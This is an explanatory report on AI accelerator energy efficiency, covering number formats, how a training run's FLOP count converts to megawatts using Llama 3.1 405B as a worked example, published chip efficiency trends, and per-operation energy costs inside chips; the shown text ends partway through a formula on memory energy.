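# AI chip energy efficiency, chip and model co-design, and the power needed for frontier training

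## How chips, number formats and time set the power a training run needs

The energy efficiency of an AI chip is the amount of arithmetic it does per unit of electricity. AI companies train their models on accelerators, which are processors built for neural network arithmetic, such as NVIDIA's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Successive generations of these chips have become more efficient. Engineers save more energy through co-design, which means choosing the chip, the format in which it stores numbers and the model's architecture to suit one another. The largest training runs still draw more power every year. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, says that their power draw roughly doubles each year because growth in model size has outweighed the gains in efficiency.

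A floating-point operation (FLOP) is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers that may have a fractional part. The work in a training run is measured in FLOP, and the speed at which a chip performs it is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Recent frontier training runs, those among the largest of their time, take around 10^26 FLOP by Ostrovsky's count.

### Power and energy

Energy is measured in joules, and power is the rate at which a machine uses energy. One watt is one joule per second, so a 700-watt chip that runs for an hour uses about 2.5 million joules, or 0.7 kilowatt-hours. A developer's electricity bill depends mostly on energy. Power determines how large the grid connection, transformers and power station must be, because they have to carry the site's highest load.

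For that reason, the power draw of a training run usually means peak capacity, the power that the chips, servers, network and cooling could require together. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) in the United States, uses this convention but cautions that a data centre with 100 megawatts (MW) of peak capacity will probably not consume 100 MW continuously.

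### What an accelerator does in a training step

A language model consists mostly of large tables of numbers, called weights or parameters. Each training step starts with a forward pass, in which the accelerators take a batch of text, cut into short pieces (tokens), and multiply the numbers that represent it by the weights of one layer after another to predict the next token. The backward pass then works from the prediction error back through the layers and computes a gradient for every weight, which is the change that would reduce the error. A routine called the optimizer applies those changes.

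Nearly all of this arithmetic is matrix multiplication, a long series of multiply-and-add operations. For every token, each weight takes part in one multiply-add on the way forward and two on the way back (one for its own gradient, one to carry the error to the layer before). A multiply-add counts as two FLOP, which gives a rule of thumb:

total FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI computing, uses this rule in its analysis of how far training can scale. The rule works well for Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024 with 405 billion parameters after training it on 15.6 trillion tokens. It gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches the total in Meta's paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Meta used batches of 16 million tokens for most of the run. A training step on one of these batches takes about six seconds on 16,384 chips at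 the speed Meta reports.

### How the formats divide up their bits

A floating-point number is scientific notation in base two. One bit holds the sign. The exponent bits fix the power of two, and so the range between the smallest and largest values the format can hold. The mantissa bits hold the digits after the leading one, as *Reliable Evaluation Protocol for Low-Precision Retrieval* (2025) explains, and they set the precision within that range. For ordinary values the formula is

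value = (−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − bias) × 1.mantissa

where the bias is a constant that lets the exponent field stand for negative powers too. Take 5.3, which equals 1.325 × 2^2. BF16, a 16-bit format from Google, has seven mantissa bits, so the fraction 0.325 has to become a multiple of 1/128. The nearest is 42/128, and the stored number is 5.3125. With three mantissa bits the nearest multiple of 1/8 is 3/8, and 5.3 turns into 5.5.

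| Format | Sign, exponent, mantissa bits | Largest finite value | 5.3 is stored as |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 1, 8, 23 | about 3.4 × 10^38 | 5.3000002 |
| FP16 | 1, 5, 10 | 65,504 | 5.3008 |
| BF16 | 1, 8, 7 | about 3.4 × 10^38 | 5.3125 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 1, 4, 3 | 448 | 5.5 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 1, 5, 2 | 57,344 | 5.0 |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 1, 2, 1 | 6 | 6 |

FP16 and BF16 are the same size, but FP16 has more precision and a narrower range. Gradients easily fall outside that range, so developers have to rescale them to stop small ones from rounding to zero. BF16 avoids this problem by keeping the whole range of FP32. *ZipCCL* (2026) describes BF16 as the most common format for training large language models, with FP32 kept for the optimizer's updates and for adding up gradients. However, *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) reports improvements in reinforcement learning from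 simply switching back to FP16.

Eight bits are too few for one layout to suit every kind of value used in training. *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (Micikevicius, Stosic and colleagues, 2022), a joint proposal from NVIDIA, Arm and Intel, defined two layouts. It recommended E4M3 (four exponent bits, three mantissa bits) for weights and activations, the intermediate results that pass between layers, and E5M2 for gradients, which need more range. E4M3 reassigns most of the bit patterns that normally represent infinity and invalid results, which raises its largest value from 240 to 448. Chip makers still differ on how to handle values above that limit. According to *Golden Ruler* (2026), a catalogue of number formats, an input of 1,000 becomes 448 under one convention and "not a number" under another, and the industry standard permits both.

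FP4 can represent only eight magnitudes: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. Training in FP4 works only with block scaling, where a small group of numbers shares one stored scale factor. FP8 also relies on scale factors, usually one for a whole table of numbers. Software multiplies the table by its scale factor so that the largest entry lands near the top of the format's range, then divides the factor out after the matrix multiplication.

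"Training in FP8" is therefore a loose phrase. The inputs to the matrix multiplications are eight bits wide, but the output sums are wider, and much of the remaining work stays in 16 or 32 bits.

### Peak speed and achieved speed

Fewer bits per number mean less data to move and smaller multiplying circuits, so a chip can do more operations per second within the same power limit. For example, the H100, the NVIDIA GPU on which Meta trained Llama 3.1, has a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s (teraFLOP/s) in BF16 and 1,979 in FP8, at a thermal design power (TDP) of 700 watts. TDP is the power a chip is rated to draw under sustained load, and that its cooling is rated to remove.

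These figures are easy to misread by a factor of two. NVIDIA's specification table lists 1,979 teraFLOP/s for BF16 and 3,958 for FP8, each with an asterisk. The asterisk means "with sparsity", as the University of Tübingen's *H100* page for users of its computing cluster notes, and the values without sparsity are half as large. Sparsity here means the chip skips multiplications by zero when the zeros fall in a fixed pattern, which ordinary training does not provide.

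The chip's energy efficiency, its ordinary peak divided by its TDP, is about 1.4 trillion FLOP/s per watt in BF16 and 2.8 trillion in FP8. A watt is one joule per second, so the same numbers also give FLOP per joule.

No training run reaches the peak, because chips wait for data from memory, for results from other chips and for repairs. A run's utilisation is the share of peak FLOP/s it achieves. Meta reports 43% on 8,192 GPUs and 41% on 16,384, then 38% in a later stage with much longer passages of text. EPRI gives 30–40% as typical of large runs. Smaller or better-tuned runs do better. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) measured 558 teraFLOP/s per H100, or 56%. It also cites 794.5 teraFLOP/s as the most an H100 achieves on matrix multiplication alone, so about a fifth of the advertised peak is out of reach even without network delays or hardware failures.

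### From a FLOP count to megawatts

With these quantities the power draw of a run follows in two lines:

number of chips = total FLOP / (duration × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation)

power draw = number of chips × watts per chip, including overhead

Overhead covers the rest of the server, the network, the cooling and losses in power distribution. If it enters as a multiple of the chip's rated watts, the two lines combine into one:

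power draw = total FLOP × overhead / (duration × utilisation × efficiency)

For a given amount of arithmetic, the power a training run needs depends on efficiency, utilisation, overhead and duration. It does not depend on the speed of the individual chip, because a chip that is twice as fast and draws twice the watts halves the number of chips needed and leaves total power unchanged. Energy is power multiplied by duration, so the energy of the run depends only on efficiency, utilisation and overhead.

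The formula's terms are not fully independent, which limits its accuracy. Epoch AI notes that it undercounts chips for very large runs, because utilisation worsens with scale. A developer may also respond to more efficient chips with a larger run, which raises the total FLOP, so the power draw may not fall. Because the formula uses rated watts, it estimates the power capacity a run requires, which can differ from the power the run actually draws.

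### Llama 3.1 405B as a worked example

Meta's 2024 run is modest by current standards, but Meta disclosed unusually many of the inputs. The run used about 4 × 10^25 FLOP on about 16,000 H100s, each with a peak of about 10^15 FLOP/s, at about 40% utilisation. With these rounded figures, the cluster does 6.4 × 10^18 useful FLOP per second, and the run takes 6.25 million seconds, or 72 days.

Epoch AI estimates that each GPU needs about 1,700 watts. It multiplies the chip's rated 700 watts by 1.96 to include the rest of the server and the network, then by 1.2 to include the data centre's cooling and power distribution. Sixteen thousand GPUs need 27 MW, about the average consumption of 23,000 American households. The chips' rated power accounts for only 11 MW of that total.

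The calculated duration is uncertain. Meta's model card, reproduced on Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* catalogue page, gives 30.84 million GPU-hours for the 405B model. That is 78 days on 16,384 GPUs, while EPRI gives 90. If all those hours went into the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, each GPU averaged about 342 teraFLOP/s, a utilisation of 35%. Lost training time explains some of the gap from 41%, since Meta counts a little over 90% of elapsed time as effective training and logged 419 unexpected interruptions in one 54-day period. The 27 MW estimate is unaffected because Meta disclosed the number of chips.

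If Meta had used 8-bit numbers and the peak rate had doubled to 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s, with everything else unchanged, the same cluster would have finished in 36 days at the same 27 MW. Alternatively, 8,000 GPUs would have finished in the original 72 days and drawn 14 MW. Either option halves the energy, but the power draw falls only if the developer uses fewer chips.

A full doubling is optimistic. NVIDIA timed the training of the same model on 2,304 H100s and found that a step took 17.7 seconds in BF16 and 11.2 seconds in FP8. Peak throughput doubled, but utilisation fell from 54% to 43%, so training ran only 1.6 times as fast. At that rate, the 72-day run needs about 10,100 GPUs and 17 MW. These timings come from the vendor's own 50-step runs on synthetic data, and they don't show whether a model trained in FP8 would be as good as one trained in BF16.

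### Three savings that are easy to confuse

"More efficient" AI training can mean fewer joules per FLOP, fewer FLOP for the same capability, or lower peak power because the run lasts longer. Variations on the Llama example show these separately. The energy column overstates actual consumption because it assumes that everything draws its full power allowance for the whole run.

| Variation on the Llama 3.1 405B run | GPUs | Days | Power draw | Energy |
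|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, as above | 16,000 | 72 | 27 MW | 47 GWh |
| Fewer joules per FLOP: 8-bit, peak doubled | 8,000 | 72 | 14 MW | 24 GWh |
| Fewer joules per FLOP: 8-bit, NVIDIA's measured speed-up | 10,100 | 72 | 17 MW | 30 GWh |
| Fewer FLOP: one tenth of the arithmetic | 1,600 | 72 | 2.7 MW | 4.7 GWh |
| Longer run: twice the duration | 8,000 | 145 | 14 MW | 47 GWh |

Better chips, shorter number formats and models that suit them reduce the joules per FLOP. Algorithmic progress, which includes better data, architectures and training methods, reduces the number of FLOP needed to reach a given level of performance. EPRI cites an estimate that each year language models have needed about a third as much computation as the year before for similar results. One of its examples is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that matched or surpassed Llama 3.1 405B on benchmarks while using around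 a tenth of the training FLOP and about 3 MW of power. DeepSeek did part of that training in 8-bit numbers, but the smaller amount of arithmetic explains most of the difference in power.

If coarse rounding makes a model learn less from each token, the developer has to train for longer or build a larger model to reach the same result, and the extra FLOP offset some of the energy saved per FLOP.

A longer training run saves no energy, because it spreads the same joules over more days. This helps a developer with a limited grid connection but does not lower the electricity bill. Published efficiency figures sometimes count longer duration as a gain. Epoch AI expects training runs in 2030 to be 24 times "more power-efficient" than Llama 3.1's, multiplying a factor of 4 for better hardware, 2 for 8-bit arithmetic and 3 for longer duration. Only the first two factors reduce the joules per FLOP,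 by a combined factor of 8.

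## Efficiency trends read from chip specifications

Dividing a chip's peak FLOP/s by its TDP, both listed on its datasheet, gives its energy efficiency, and comparing chips of different ages gives a trend. Published estimates from this method range from 26% to 55% growth a year. After five years, chips would be 3.2 times as efficient at the lower rate and nine times as efficient at the higher one, so a given training run would need nearly three times as much power at the lower rate.

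### How datasheets become a growth rate

The usual assumption is that efficiency grows by a constant percentage each year. Analysts therefore fit the curve

efficiency = a × e^(b × t)

where t is the release date in years. Taking logarithms of both sides turns the curve into a straight line with slope b, which an ordinary linear regression can estimate. Annual growth is then e^b − 1 and the doubling time is ln 2 / b. A slope of 0.231, for example, means growth of 26% a year and a doubling every 3.0 years.

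Datasheets cover old chips as well as new ones. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) uses them because no benchmark or AI model has results for every GPU from 2007 to 2025. Efficiency calculated from a datasheet is peak FLOP/s divided by TDP, but a chip may never reach both figures at the same time. NVIDIA calculates peak FLOP/s at the boost clock, a top speed that the chip may not hold for long, while TDP describes sustained load. Chip makers also define TDP in different ways.

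If a maker keeps the same conventions from one generation to the next, most of these errors cancel out of its growth rate, but they remain in comparisons between makers.

### The published estimates

Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) gives the slowest estimate. It covers 47 accelerators used in notable machine learning experiments between 2010 and 2023. For the 43 chips with enough data, efficiency doubled every 3.0 years (interval 2.7 to 3.3), or grew 26% a year (23–29%). Across 1,948 GPUs, few of them common in AI training, efficiency doubled every 2.7 years.

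Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* used a similar rate of 1.28 times a year. Compounded to 2030, this rate gives the factor of 4 for better hardware from the end of the previous section.

Narrower selections of chips show faster efficiency growth. According to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), the efficiency of leading GPUs and TPUs doubles about every two years. EPRI describes Epoch's sample as nine widely used AI chips and gives an interval of 30–60% a year for the growth rate. Del Sozzo and colleagues found even faster growth, 55.4% a year, for NVIDIA's top datacenter GPU of each year from 2007 to 2025.

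Koomey's law describes a longer record of exponential growth in the number of computations a computer can do per unit of energy. That number doubled every 1.57 years until about 2000 and has doubled about every 2.6 years since. These rates equal growth of 55% and 31% a year, which matches the range of 30–55% since 1950 that EPRI quotes.

| Estimate | Sample | Growth per year | Doubling time | Gain over five years |
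|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 | 43 accelerators, 2010–2023, in FP32 | 26% (23–29%) | 3.0 years (2.7–3.3) | 3.2× |
| Epoch AI, projection to 2030 | GPUs used for machine learning | 28% | 2.8 years | 3.4× |
| Epoch AI, leading chips | Nine widely used chips | 40% (30–60%) | 2.1 years (1.5–2.6) | 5.4× |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | NVIDIA's top GPU of each year, 2007–2025, in FP16 | 55% | 1.57 years | 9.1× |
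| Koomey's law, before 2000 | Computers in general | 55% | 1.57 years | 9.1× |
| Koomey's law, since 2000 | Computers in general | 31% | 2.6 years | 3.8× |

The match between the rates for NVIDIA's best GPUs and the computers of the last century is partly a coincidence, because the GPUs reached theirs with help from a change in the kind of arithmetic they do.

### Why the estimates differ

The 26% figure is for FP32 arithmetic, which frontier developers no longer use for most of a training run. Ranking chips by FP32 efficiency can therefore put the wrong one first. NVIDIA's L40 was the most efficient chip in Epoch AI's 2023 sample, at 0.30 trillion FLOP/s per watt in FP32, compared with about 0.10 trillion for the H100. In 16-bit matrix multiplication, the H100 is more efficient, at about 1.4 trillion compared with about 0.6 trillion for the L40. Using FP32 throughout gives a consistent series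 over 13 years, but the series leaves out circuits that received much of the later engineering effort.

The most important of these circuits is the tensor core, which NVIDIA introduced in 2017. An ordinary GPU core does one multiply-add per clock cycle. A first-generation tensor core did 64, enough to multiply two 4×4 matrices and add a third. NVIDIA's 2016 P100, which had no tensor cores, had a 16-bit peak of 21 teraFLOP/s. The 2017 V100, which had them, reached about 120 teraFLOP/s at the same rated power of 300 watts. Efficiency rose almost sixfold in little more than a year, without any change in the number of bits.

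Del Sozzo and colleagues deliberately include this jump. Their FP16 series uses FP32 speeds for chips before 2016, which had no 16-bit circuits, then ordinary FP16 speeds, and then tensor core speeds. They argue that studies that separate tensor operations from the rest understate FP16 speed growth by 26 to 37 percentage points a year, because a buyer of the newer chip gets the higher speed.

A trend that includes the introduction of tensor cores fairly describes what buyers gained, but it is a weaker basis for a forecast because a chip maker can add tensor cores to a product line only once. Between the V100 and the H100, which both have tensor cores, 16-bit efficiency rose from 0.4 to 1.4 trillion FLOP/s per watt in a little over five years. That is about 27% a year, close to the low-end estimates.

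Del Sozzo and colleagues themselves raise a similar objection to "Huang's law", a claim about GPU progress named after NVIDIA's chief executive. The law compares older chips in FP16 with newer ones in FP4, which gives a growth rate almost twice the one they found. They consider it implausible that number formats can keep getting narrower.

The start date of the nine-chip sample matters for the same reason. EPRI gives it as 2019 in the text of its white paper but as 2016 in the caption of the accompanying chart. A sample starting in 2019 would consist mainly of chips with dedicated matrix units. One starting in 2016 could include the P100, and efficiency grew by 60% a year from the P100 to the H100. If 2016 is correct, some of the 40% probably comes from the one-time switch to tensor cores.

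A small sample also adds uncertainty, because a single chip near either end of the period can change the slope of the fitted line. EPRI considers the 26% estimate more statistically robust but says 40% may better represent the leading chips, which could be improving faster than the rest.

Looking only at leading chips seems to affect the measured efficiency trend less than the choice of number format does. Del Sozzo and colleagues repeated their analysis on all 102 NVIDIA datacenter GPUs in their dataset, and FP16 efficiency grew at nearly the same rate as it did for the best GPU of each year. The best GPUs gained speed faster, but their power ratings also rose faster. This result covers only NVIDIA datacenter GPUs, whereas the 2023 sample also includes consumer graphics cards and Google's TPUs.

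For its own projection, EPRI averages 26% and 40% to get efficiency growth of 33% a year. It then adds the effect of a narrower format. If developers switch from 16-bit to 8-bit training over five years and this doubles efficiency, the switch contributes about 15% a year, which raises the total to 52%. It is sensible to keep the two effects separate, because the 15% ends when the switch is complete.

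### From the H100 to the B200

A single step between generations shows how much the arithmetic depends on small choices. NVIDIA's B200, the successor to the H100, has 2.27 times the peak FLOP/s in the same format. Its TDP is 1,000 watts, against 700 for the H100. The gain in efficiency is therefore

2.27 / (1,000 / 700) = 1.59

or 59%. EPRI publishes 62% from the same inputs, a difference small enough to be rounding. Much of the B200's extra speed comes from its size, since NVIDIA builds it from two large pieces of silicon that work as one GPU. That explains why speed more than doubled while efficiency rose by much less.

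The annual rate implied by the 59% gain depends on the dates used. The H100 began shipping in late 2022 and the B200 in late 2024, which gives 26% a year, or 27% with EPRI's figure. Epoch AI's table of peak speeds instead dates the H100 to September 2022 and the B200 to March 2024, when NVIDIA announced it. Those dates are only 18 months apart, which raises the rate to 36% a year. Such shifts hardly matter over a decade of data, but they can determine whether one new chip appears to be above or below the trend.

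### Chips of 2025 and 2026

The table below extends the series to newer chips. All values are dense, meaning without sparsity.

| Chip | Year | Rated watts | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 | 2022 | 700 | 1.4 | 2.8 | no support |
| NVIDIA B200 | 2024 | 1,000 | 2.2 | 4.5 | 9.0 |
| NVIDIA B300 (Blackwell Ultra) | 2025 | 1,100 | 2.0 | 4.1 | 12.7 |
| AMD MI355X | 2025 | 1,400 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 7.2 |
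| NVIDIA Rubin | 2026 | 1,800 | 2.2 | 9.7 | 19.4 |

*Efficiency in trillion FLOP/s per watt, dense.*

Some of these entries are less certain than others. The B300 and MI355X rows use figures from Del Sozzo and colleagues. They inferred the B300's power rating from an eight-GPU system because NVIDIA now publishes less detail on individual chips. They put AMD's MI355X at 1.12 times the B300's FP16 speed and 1.27 times its TDP. The 8-bit and 4-bit values for the B200 and the MI355X assume that speed doubles each time the bit width halves, which Del Sozzo and colleagues say is the normal pattern. Epoch AI lists a higher 16-bit peak for the B300, about 2,500 teraFLOP/s, which would raise its entry from 2.0 to 2.3.

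Rubin is the GPU in NVIDIA's Vera Rubin systems, which began shipping in August 2026. NVIDIA's datasheet lists dense peaks of 4,000 teraFLOP/s in BF16, 17,500 in FP8 and 35,000 in NVFP4, the company's own 4-bit format with block scaling. It does not list a TDP for the GPU. The 1,800 watts is the power per GPU that NVIDIA assumed in a performance chart for a four-GPU system, as stated in the small print under the chart. The datasheet, from June 2026, labels its specifications preliminary, and at least one has already changed. It lists memory bandwidth as 22 terabytes per second, but NVIDIA's product page lists 19.2.

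Rubin's headline speed of 50,000 teraFLOP/s in NVFP4 is footnoted as a sparse figure for inference, the running of finished models. Using it here would overstate 4-bit efficiency by 43%. Another chart in NVIDIA's datasheet shows an eight-GPU Rubin server producing ten times as many tokens per megawatt as a B200 server, but according to the note beneath it, the chart compares sparse arithmetic on Rubin with dense arithmetic on the B200.

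Google's and Amazon's chips are harder to place on this scale. Epoch AI lists 16-bit peaks of about 920 teraFLOP/s for Google's TPU v6e and 670 for Amazon's Trainium2, both from 2024, but not the power ratings needed to calculate their efficiency. Google instead compares each TPU with an earlier one, and according to EPRI, the v6e is 67% more efficient than the v5e from a year earlier. That ratio can be used to estimate a growth rate, but not to compare the v6e with Rubin or the MI355X.

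A chip with high energy efficiency on its specification sheet is not necessarily a good training chip. In October 2024, Meta's MTIA was the most efficient accelerator in 16-bit arithmetic on Epoch AI's list, ahead of the H100, at up to 2.1 teraFLOP/s per watt. But its peak speed of about 180 teraFLOP/s is less than a fifth of the H100's, so a frontier run would need several times as many chips and connections between them.

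### Recent gains come from narrower formats

In the 16-bit column, NVIDIA's efficiency has stayed at about 2 trillion FLOP/s per watt since the B200. It rose by a factor of 1.6 from the H100 to Rubin, in just under four years. That is about 12% a year, less than half the lowest estimate of the long-run rate.

This result assumes that Rubin draws 1,800 watts, but only a much lower figure would reverse it. Rubin would have to draw only about 1,100 watts for 16-bit efficiency to have kept growing at 27% a year since the H100.

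Efficiency follows a different pattern in 8-bit arithmetic, where the B200 and B300 are about even and Rubin more than doubles the B200's efficiency. From the H100 to Rubin, 8-bit efficiency grew by about 38% a year. The 4-bit column rises with every NVIDIA generation, from 9.0 to 12.7 to 19.4.

The ratios between columns show NVIDIA's shift toward lower-precision arithmetic. The H100 runs 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones, while Rubin runs them 4.4 times as fast. The B300 reflects a similar shift from 8-bit to 4-bit arithmetic, with 4-bit operations running about 3.1 times as fast as 8-bit ones. Silicon area and power are limited, and NVIDIA appears to have given most of the new capacity to FP8 and FP4.

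Peak speed in some other formats has fallen on NVIDIA's top GPUs since the H100. It has fallen in FP64, the 64-bit format that many scientific simulations use, and also in 8-bit integer arithmetic. The H100 can do 1,980 trillion 8-bit integer operations a second and Rubin can do 250 trillion, a drop of about 95% in speed per watt. NVIDIA had replaced one 8-bit format with another, so a trend fitted to integer arithmetic alone would give the false impression that its chips had become much less efficient.

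A developer who trains in BF16 and replaces B200s with Rubins should therefore expect little energy saving from the chip itself. Moving from BF16 on the H100 to FP8 on Rubin gives 6.9 times as many peak FLOP per joule. Changing format on the H100 would already have given a factor of 2, and the remaining factor of 3.4 comes from better 8-bit hardware. Moving to 4-bit training would double the total gain to nearly 14 times, provided that the model trains as well at the lower precision.

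NVIDIA's training projection is consistent with this reading. NVIDIA expects eight-GPU Rubin systems to match the training performance of B200 systems with a quarter as many GPUs, and attributes this partly to four times the 4-bit training speed. Each Rubin GPU draws 1,800 watts, compared with 1,000 for a B200, so the Rubin GPUs would draw 45% of the power in total. This 2.2-fold saving is in line with the 4-bit column of the table, but a developer who kept training in 16 bits would lose most of it.

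### What chip ratings leave out

Efficiency may have improved more in the rest of the site than in the chip. NVIDIA says a 100 MW site built to its design can hold 40,000 Rubin GPUs. That is 2,500 watts per GPU for everything, including processors, network and cooling, or 1.4 times the 1,800 watts assumed for the GPU. Site power per H100 was estimated in the previous section at about 2.4 times the GPU's rating.

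On these figures, 16-bit efficiency for the whole site rose from about 0.6 to 1.6 trillion FLOP/s per watt, or roughly 29% a year, even though the chip improved much more slowly. The comparison is rough because it uses an independent estimate for older data centres and a vendor's plan for new ones. The plan also relies on NVIDIA's power management, so it may not provide enough power to run every GPU at its full rating at once. If so, part of the apparent gain comes from connecting more GPUs to the same grid supply.

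Memory has also improved more slowly than arithmetic. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that memory bandwidth (the rate at which a GPU can move data to and from its memory) per watt of rated power grew by 19% a year on NVIDIA's top GPUs, while FP16 speed per watt grew by 55%. The more often chips wait for data, the less a training run benefits from the efficiency gains on the datasheet, although narrower number formats ease this constraint somewhat.

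## Where the energy goes inside a chip, and how far it can fall

A digital chip spends most of its energy charging and discharging tiny capacitors. Every wire and transistor input holds a little charge. To turn a 0 into a 1, the circuit charges a wire up to the supply voltage, and to turn it back, the circuit lets the charge drain away as heat. The energy stored on the wire is

E = ½ × C × V²

where C is its capacitance, the charge it holds per volt, and V is the supply voltage. A full cycle of charging and discharging draws twice this amount, because resistance turns an equal amount into heat on the way in. Engineers can therefore save energy by lowering the voltage, by making wires shorter and transistors smaller, or by switching fewer of them per operation.

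Voltage matters most because the energy per operation scales with its square. Dally (2023), in *Energy Efficiency and AI Hardware*, gives about 0.5 volts as a current value, which needs about half the energy of 0.7 volts and a quarter of that of 1 volt. Lowering the voltage also slows the chip. Dally, who is NVIDIA's chief scientist, lists a test chip that runs at 1,760 MHz at 1.05 volts but only 152 MHz at 0.46 volts. By the square relationship, the lower voltage cuts the energy per operation about fivefold, but the chip does about a twelfth as much work per second.

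### Dennard scaling

Until about 2004, chip makers could lower the voltage with every generation. Each generation shrank the transistor's length and width to about 0.7 of their previous size, and capacitance and voltage fell by the same factor. The energy per switch therefore dropped to 0.7 × 0.7², or 0.34 of its previous value. A chip of the same size could hold twice as many transistors, switch them 1.4 times as fast and still give off about the same heat. Engineers call this Dennard scaling, after Robert Dennard.

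Voltage reductions ended because a transistor never switches off completely. Lower voltages leave less difference between "on" and "off", and beyond a certain point leakage cancels the saving. Without further voltage reductions, a new generation cuts the energy per switch only to about 0.7 of its previous value, a gain of 1.4 times compared with nearly 3 times before. Borkar (2013) expected this pattern to hold from 45-nanometre (nm) manufacturing down to 5 nm, with density almost doubling each generation while voltage and frequency stayed nearly flat. Heat per square millimetre therefore rises with each generation, as Jouppi (2025) points out in *Architectures for the AI Era*. This is part of the reason GPU power ratings keep rising.

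The gains from smaller transistors have been modest since then. *Ten Lessons from Three Generations of Google TPUs* (McLellan, 2021) reports that Google engineers found the energy used by basic operations fell by an average factor of 2.6 between 45 nm and 7 nm. Those two generations reached the market about ten years apart, so efficiency improved by about 10% a year. Even the lowest estimate of long-run efficiency growth for AI chips is higher, at 26% a year.

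The National Academies' *Implications of Artificial Intelligence–Related Data Center Electricity Use and Emissions* (2025) records Dally telling a workshop that AI hardware became 1,250 times as efficient between 2012 and 2024, and that the large gains came from number formats rather than smaller transistors. Doing more work per instruction also saved energy. By Dally's figures for 45 nm chips, fetching an instruction and its inputs uses about 30 picojoules (pJ, trillionths of a joule). An ordinary 16-bit multiply-add uses 1.5 pJ, so the overhead is twenty times the arithmetic. A tensor core instruction has the same 30 pJ overhead but does 110 pJ of arithmetic. Dally now puts the overhead below 10%, so reducing it further would save little more energy.

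### Energy per operation

Figures for the energy of individual operations usually come from Horowitz's 2014 conference talk, *Computing's Energy Problem (and what we can do about it)*, which covers 45 nm chips. *The Rise of Low Precision Floating Point* (Lemieux and Overton, 2026) gives newer figures for 7 nm, in femtojoules (fJ, thousandths of a picojoule).

| Operation at 7 nm | Energy (fJ) | Relative to 8-bit addition |
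|---|---|---|
| 8-bit integer addition | 7 | 1 |
| 32-bit integer addition | 30 | 4 |
| 8-bit integer multiplication | 70 | 10 |
| 32-bit integer multiplication | 1,480 | 210 |
| BF16 addition | 110 | 16 |
| FP32 addition | 380 | 54 |
| BF16 multiplication | 210 | 30 |
| FP32 multiplication | 1,310 | 190 |
| 64-bit access to a small (8 KiB) on-chip memory | 7,500 | 1,100 |
| 64-bit access to HBM2 | 350,000 | 50,000 |
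| 64-bit access to ordinary DDR memory | 1,300,000 | 185,000 |

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the stacked memory beside the processor in an AI accelerator. One 64-bit access to it uses as much energy as 1,700 BF16 multiplications.

Arithmetic has also improved faster than on-chip data movement. Horowitz's figure for an 8-bit addition, quoted by Jouppi, was 0.03 pJ, so that operation now takes about a quarter of the energy. Multipliers improved by 2.1 to 3.2 times from 45 nm to 7 nm, according to kevins981's notes on the Google paper (*#10 Ten Lessons From Three Generations Shaped Google's TPUv4i*, 2021). On-chip memory improved by only 1.3 to 2.4 times, and wires by less than 2 times. Off-chip memory improved by 6.3 times, but mostly because manufacturers moved it next to the processor, a gain they can't repeat.

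Moving data takes a lot of energy because of the distance it travels. Dally's rule of thumb is 100 fJ to move one bit one millimetre across a chip and 1 fJ per bit for an addition, so an addition uses as much energy as moving its inputs 0.01 mm. At that rate, a 48 mm round trip across a GPU takes 4.8 pJ per bit, almost as much as fetching a bit from HBM.

### Why multipliers shrink faster than the data

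A chip multiplies binary numbers as in long multiplication on paper, multiplying every digit of one number by every digit of the other. Two n-bit numbers therefore produce n² one-bit products, which adders then sum. A 4-bit multiplier needs 16 logic gates for the products and 12 small adders, while an 8-bit multiplier needs 64 gates and more adders.

In a floating-point number, this applies only to the significand, which is the mantissa plus the leading 1 that the format doesn't store. The chip just adds the exponents. But to move the number, the chip has to send every bit, and each bit takes about the same energy.

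| Format | Bits to move | Significand bits | One-bit products |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 32 | 24 | 576 |
| FP16 | 16 | 11 | 121 |
| BF16 | 16 | 8 | 64 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 8 | 4 | 16 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 8 | 3 | 9 |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 4 | 2 | 4 |

Going from BF16 to E4M3 halves the size of the data and shrinks the multiplier to about a quarter of its size. A BF16 multiplier is about half the size of an FP16 multiplier, though both formats use 16 bits.

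Real circuits follow the square law loosely. It predicts that an FP32 multiplication uses nine times as much energy as a BF16 one, but the ratio in the 7 nm figures is 6.2. *Balancing FP8 Computation Accuracy and Efficiency on Digital CIM* (2026) reports estimates from a finished circuit layout of 77.9 trillion FLOP/s per watt for 4-bit significands and 20.4 trillion for 8-bit ones, a ratio of 3.8, close to the predicted 4. On NVIDIA's test chip, which also moves and stores the data, 4-bit integers were only 2.3 times as efficient as 8-bit ones.

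Additions also limit the gain from narrower formats. Lemieux and Overton note that in these formats additions now use more energy than multiplications. Adding to a running total in FP32 takes 380 fJ, while the BF16 multiplication before it takes 210 fJ. Switching the inputs to FP8 reduces only the multiplication energy, because the total stays in FP32. Designers avoid some of the addition energy by summing many products at once. NVIDIA's test chip sums 64 four-bit products before adding the result to the 24-bit total. Even so, the energy used by additions helps explain why halving the bit width has usually doubled a GPU's peak speed, not quadrupled it.

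### One matrix multiplication, with and without reuse

Whether arithmetic or memory takes more energy depends on how often the chip uses a number after fetching it. Engineers measure this as arithmetic intensity, the number of operations per byte moved. The roofline model plots a chip's attainable speed against it, and the curve rises and then flattens like a roof. Verhelst, Benini and Verma (2025), in *How to keep pushing ML accelerator performance?*, apply the same idea to energy:

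energy per FLOP = energy of the arithmetic + (energy per byte / FLOP per byte), with one such memory term for each level of memory

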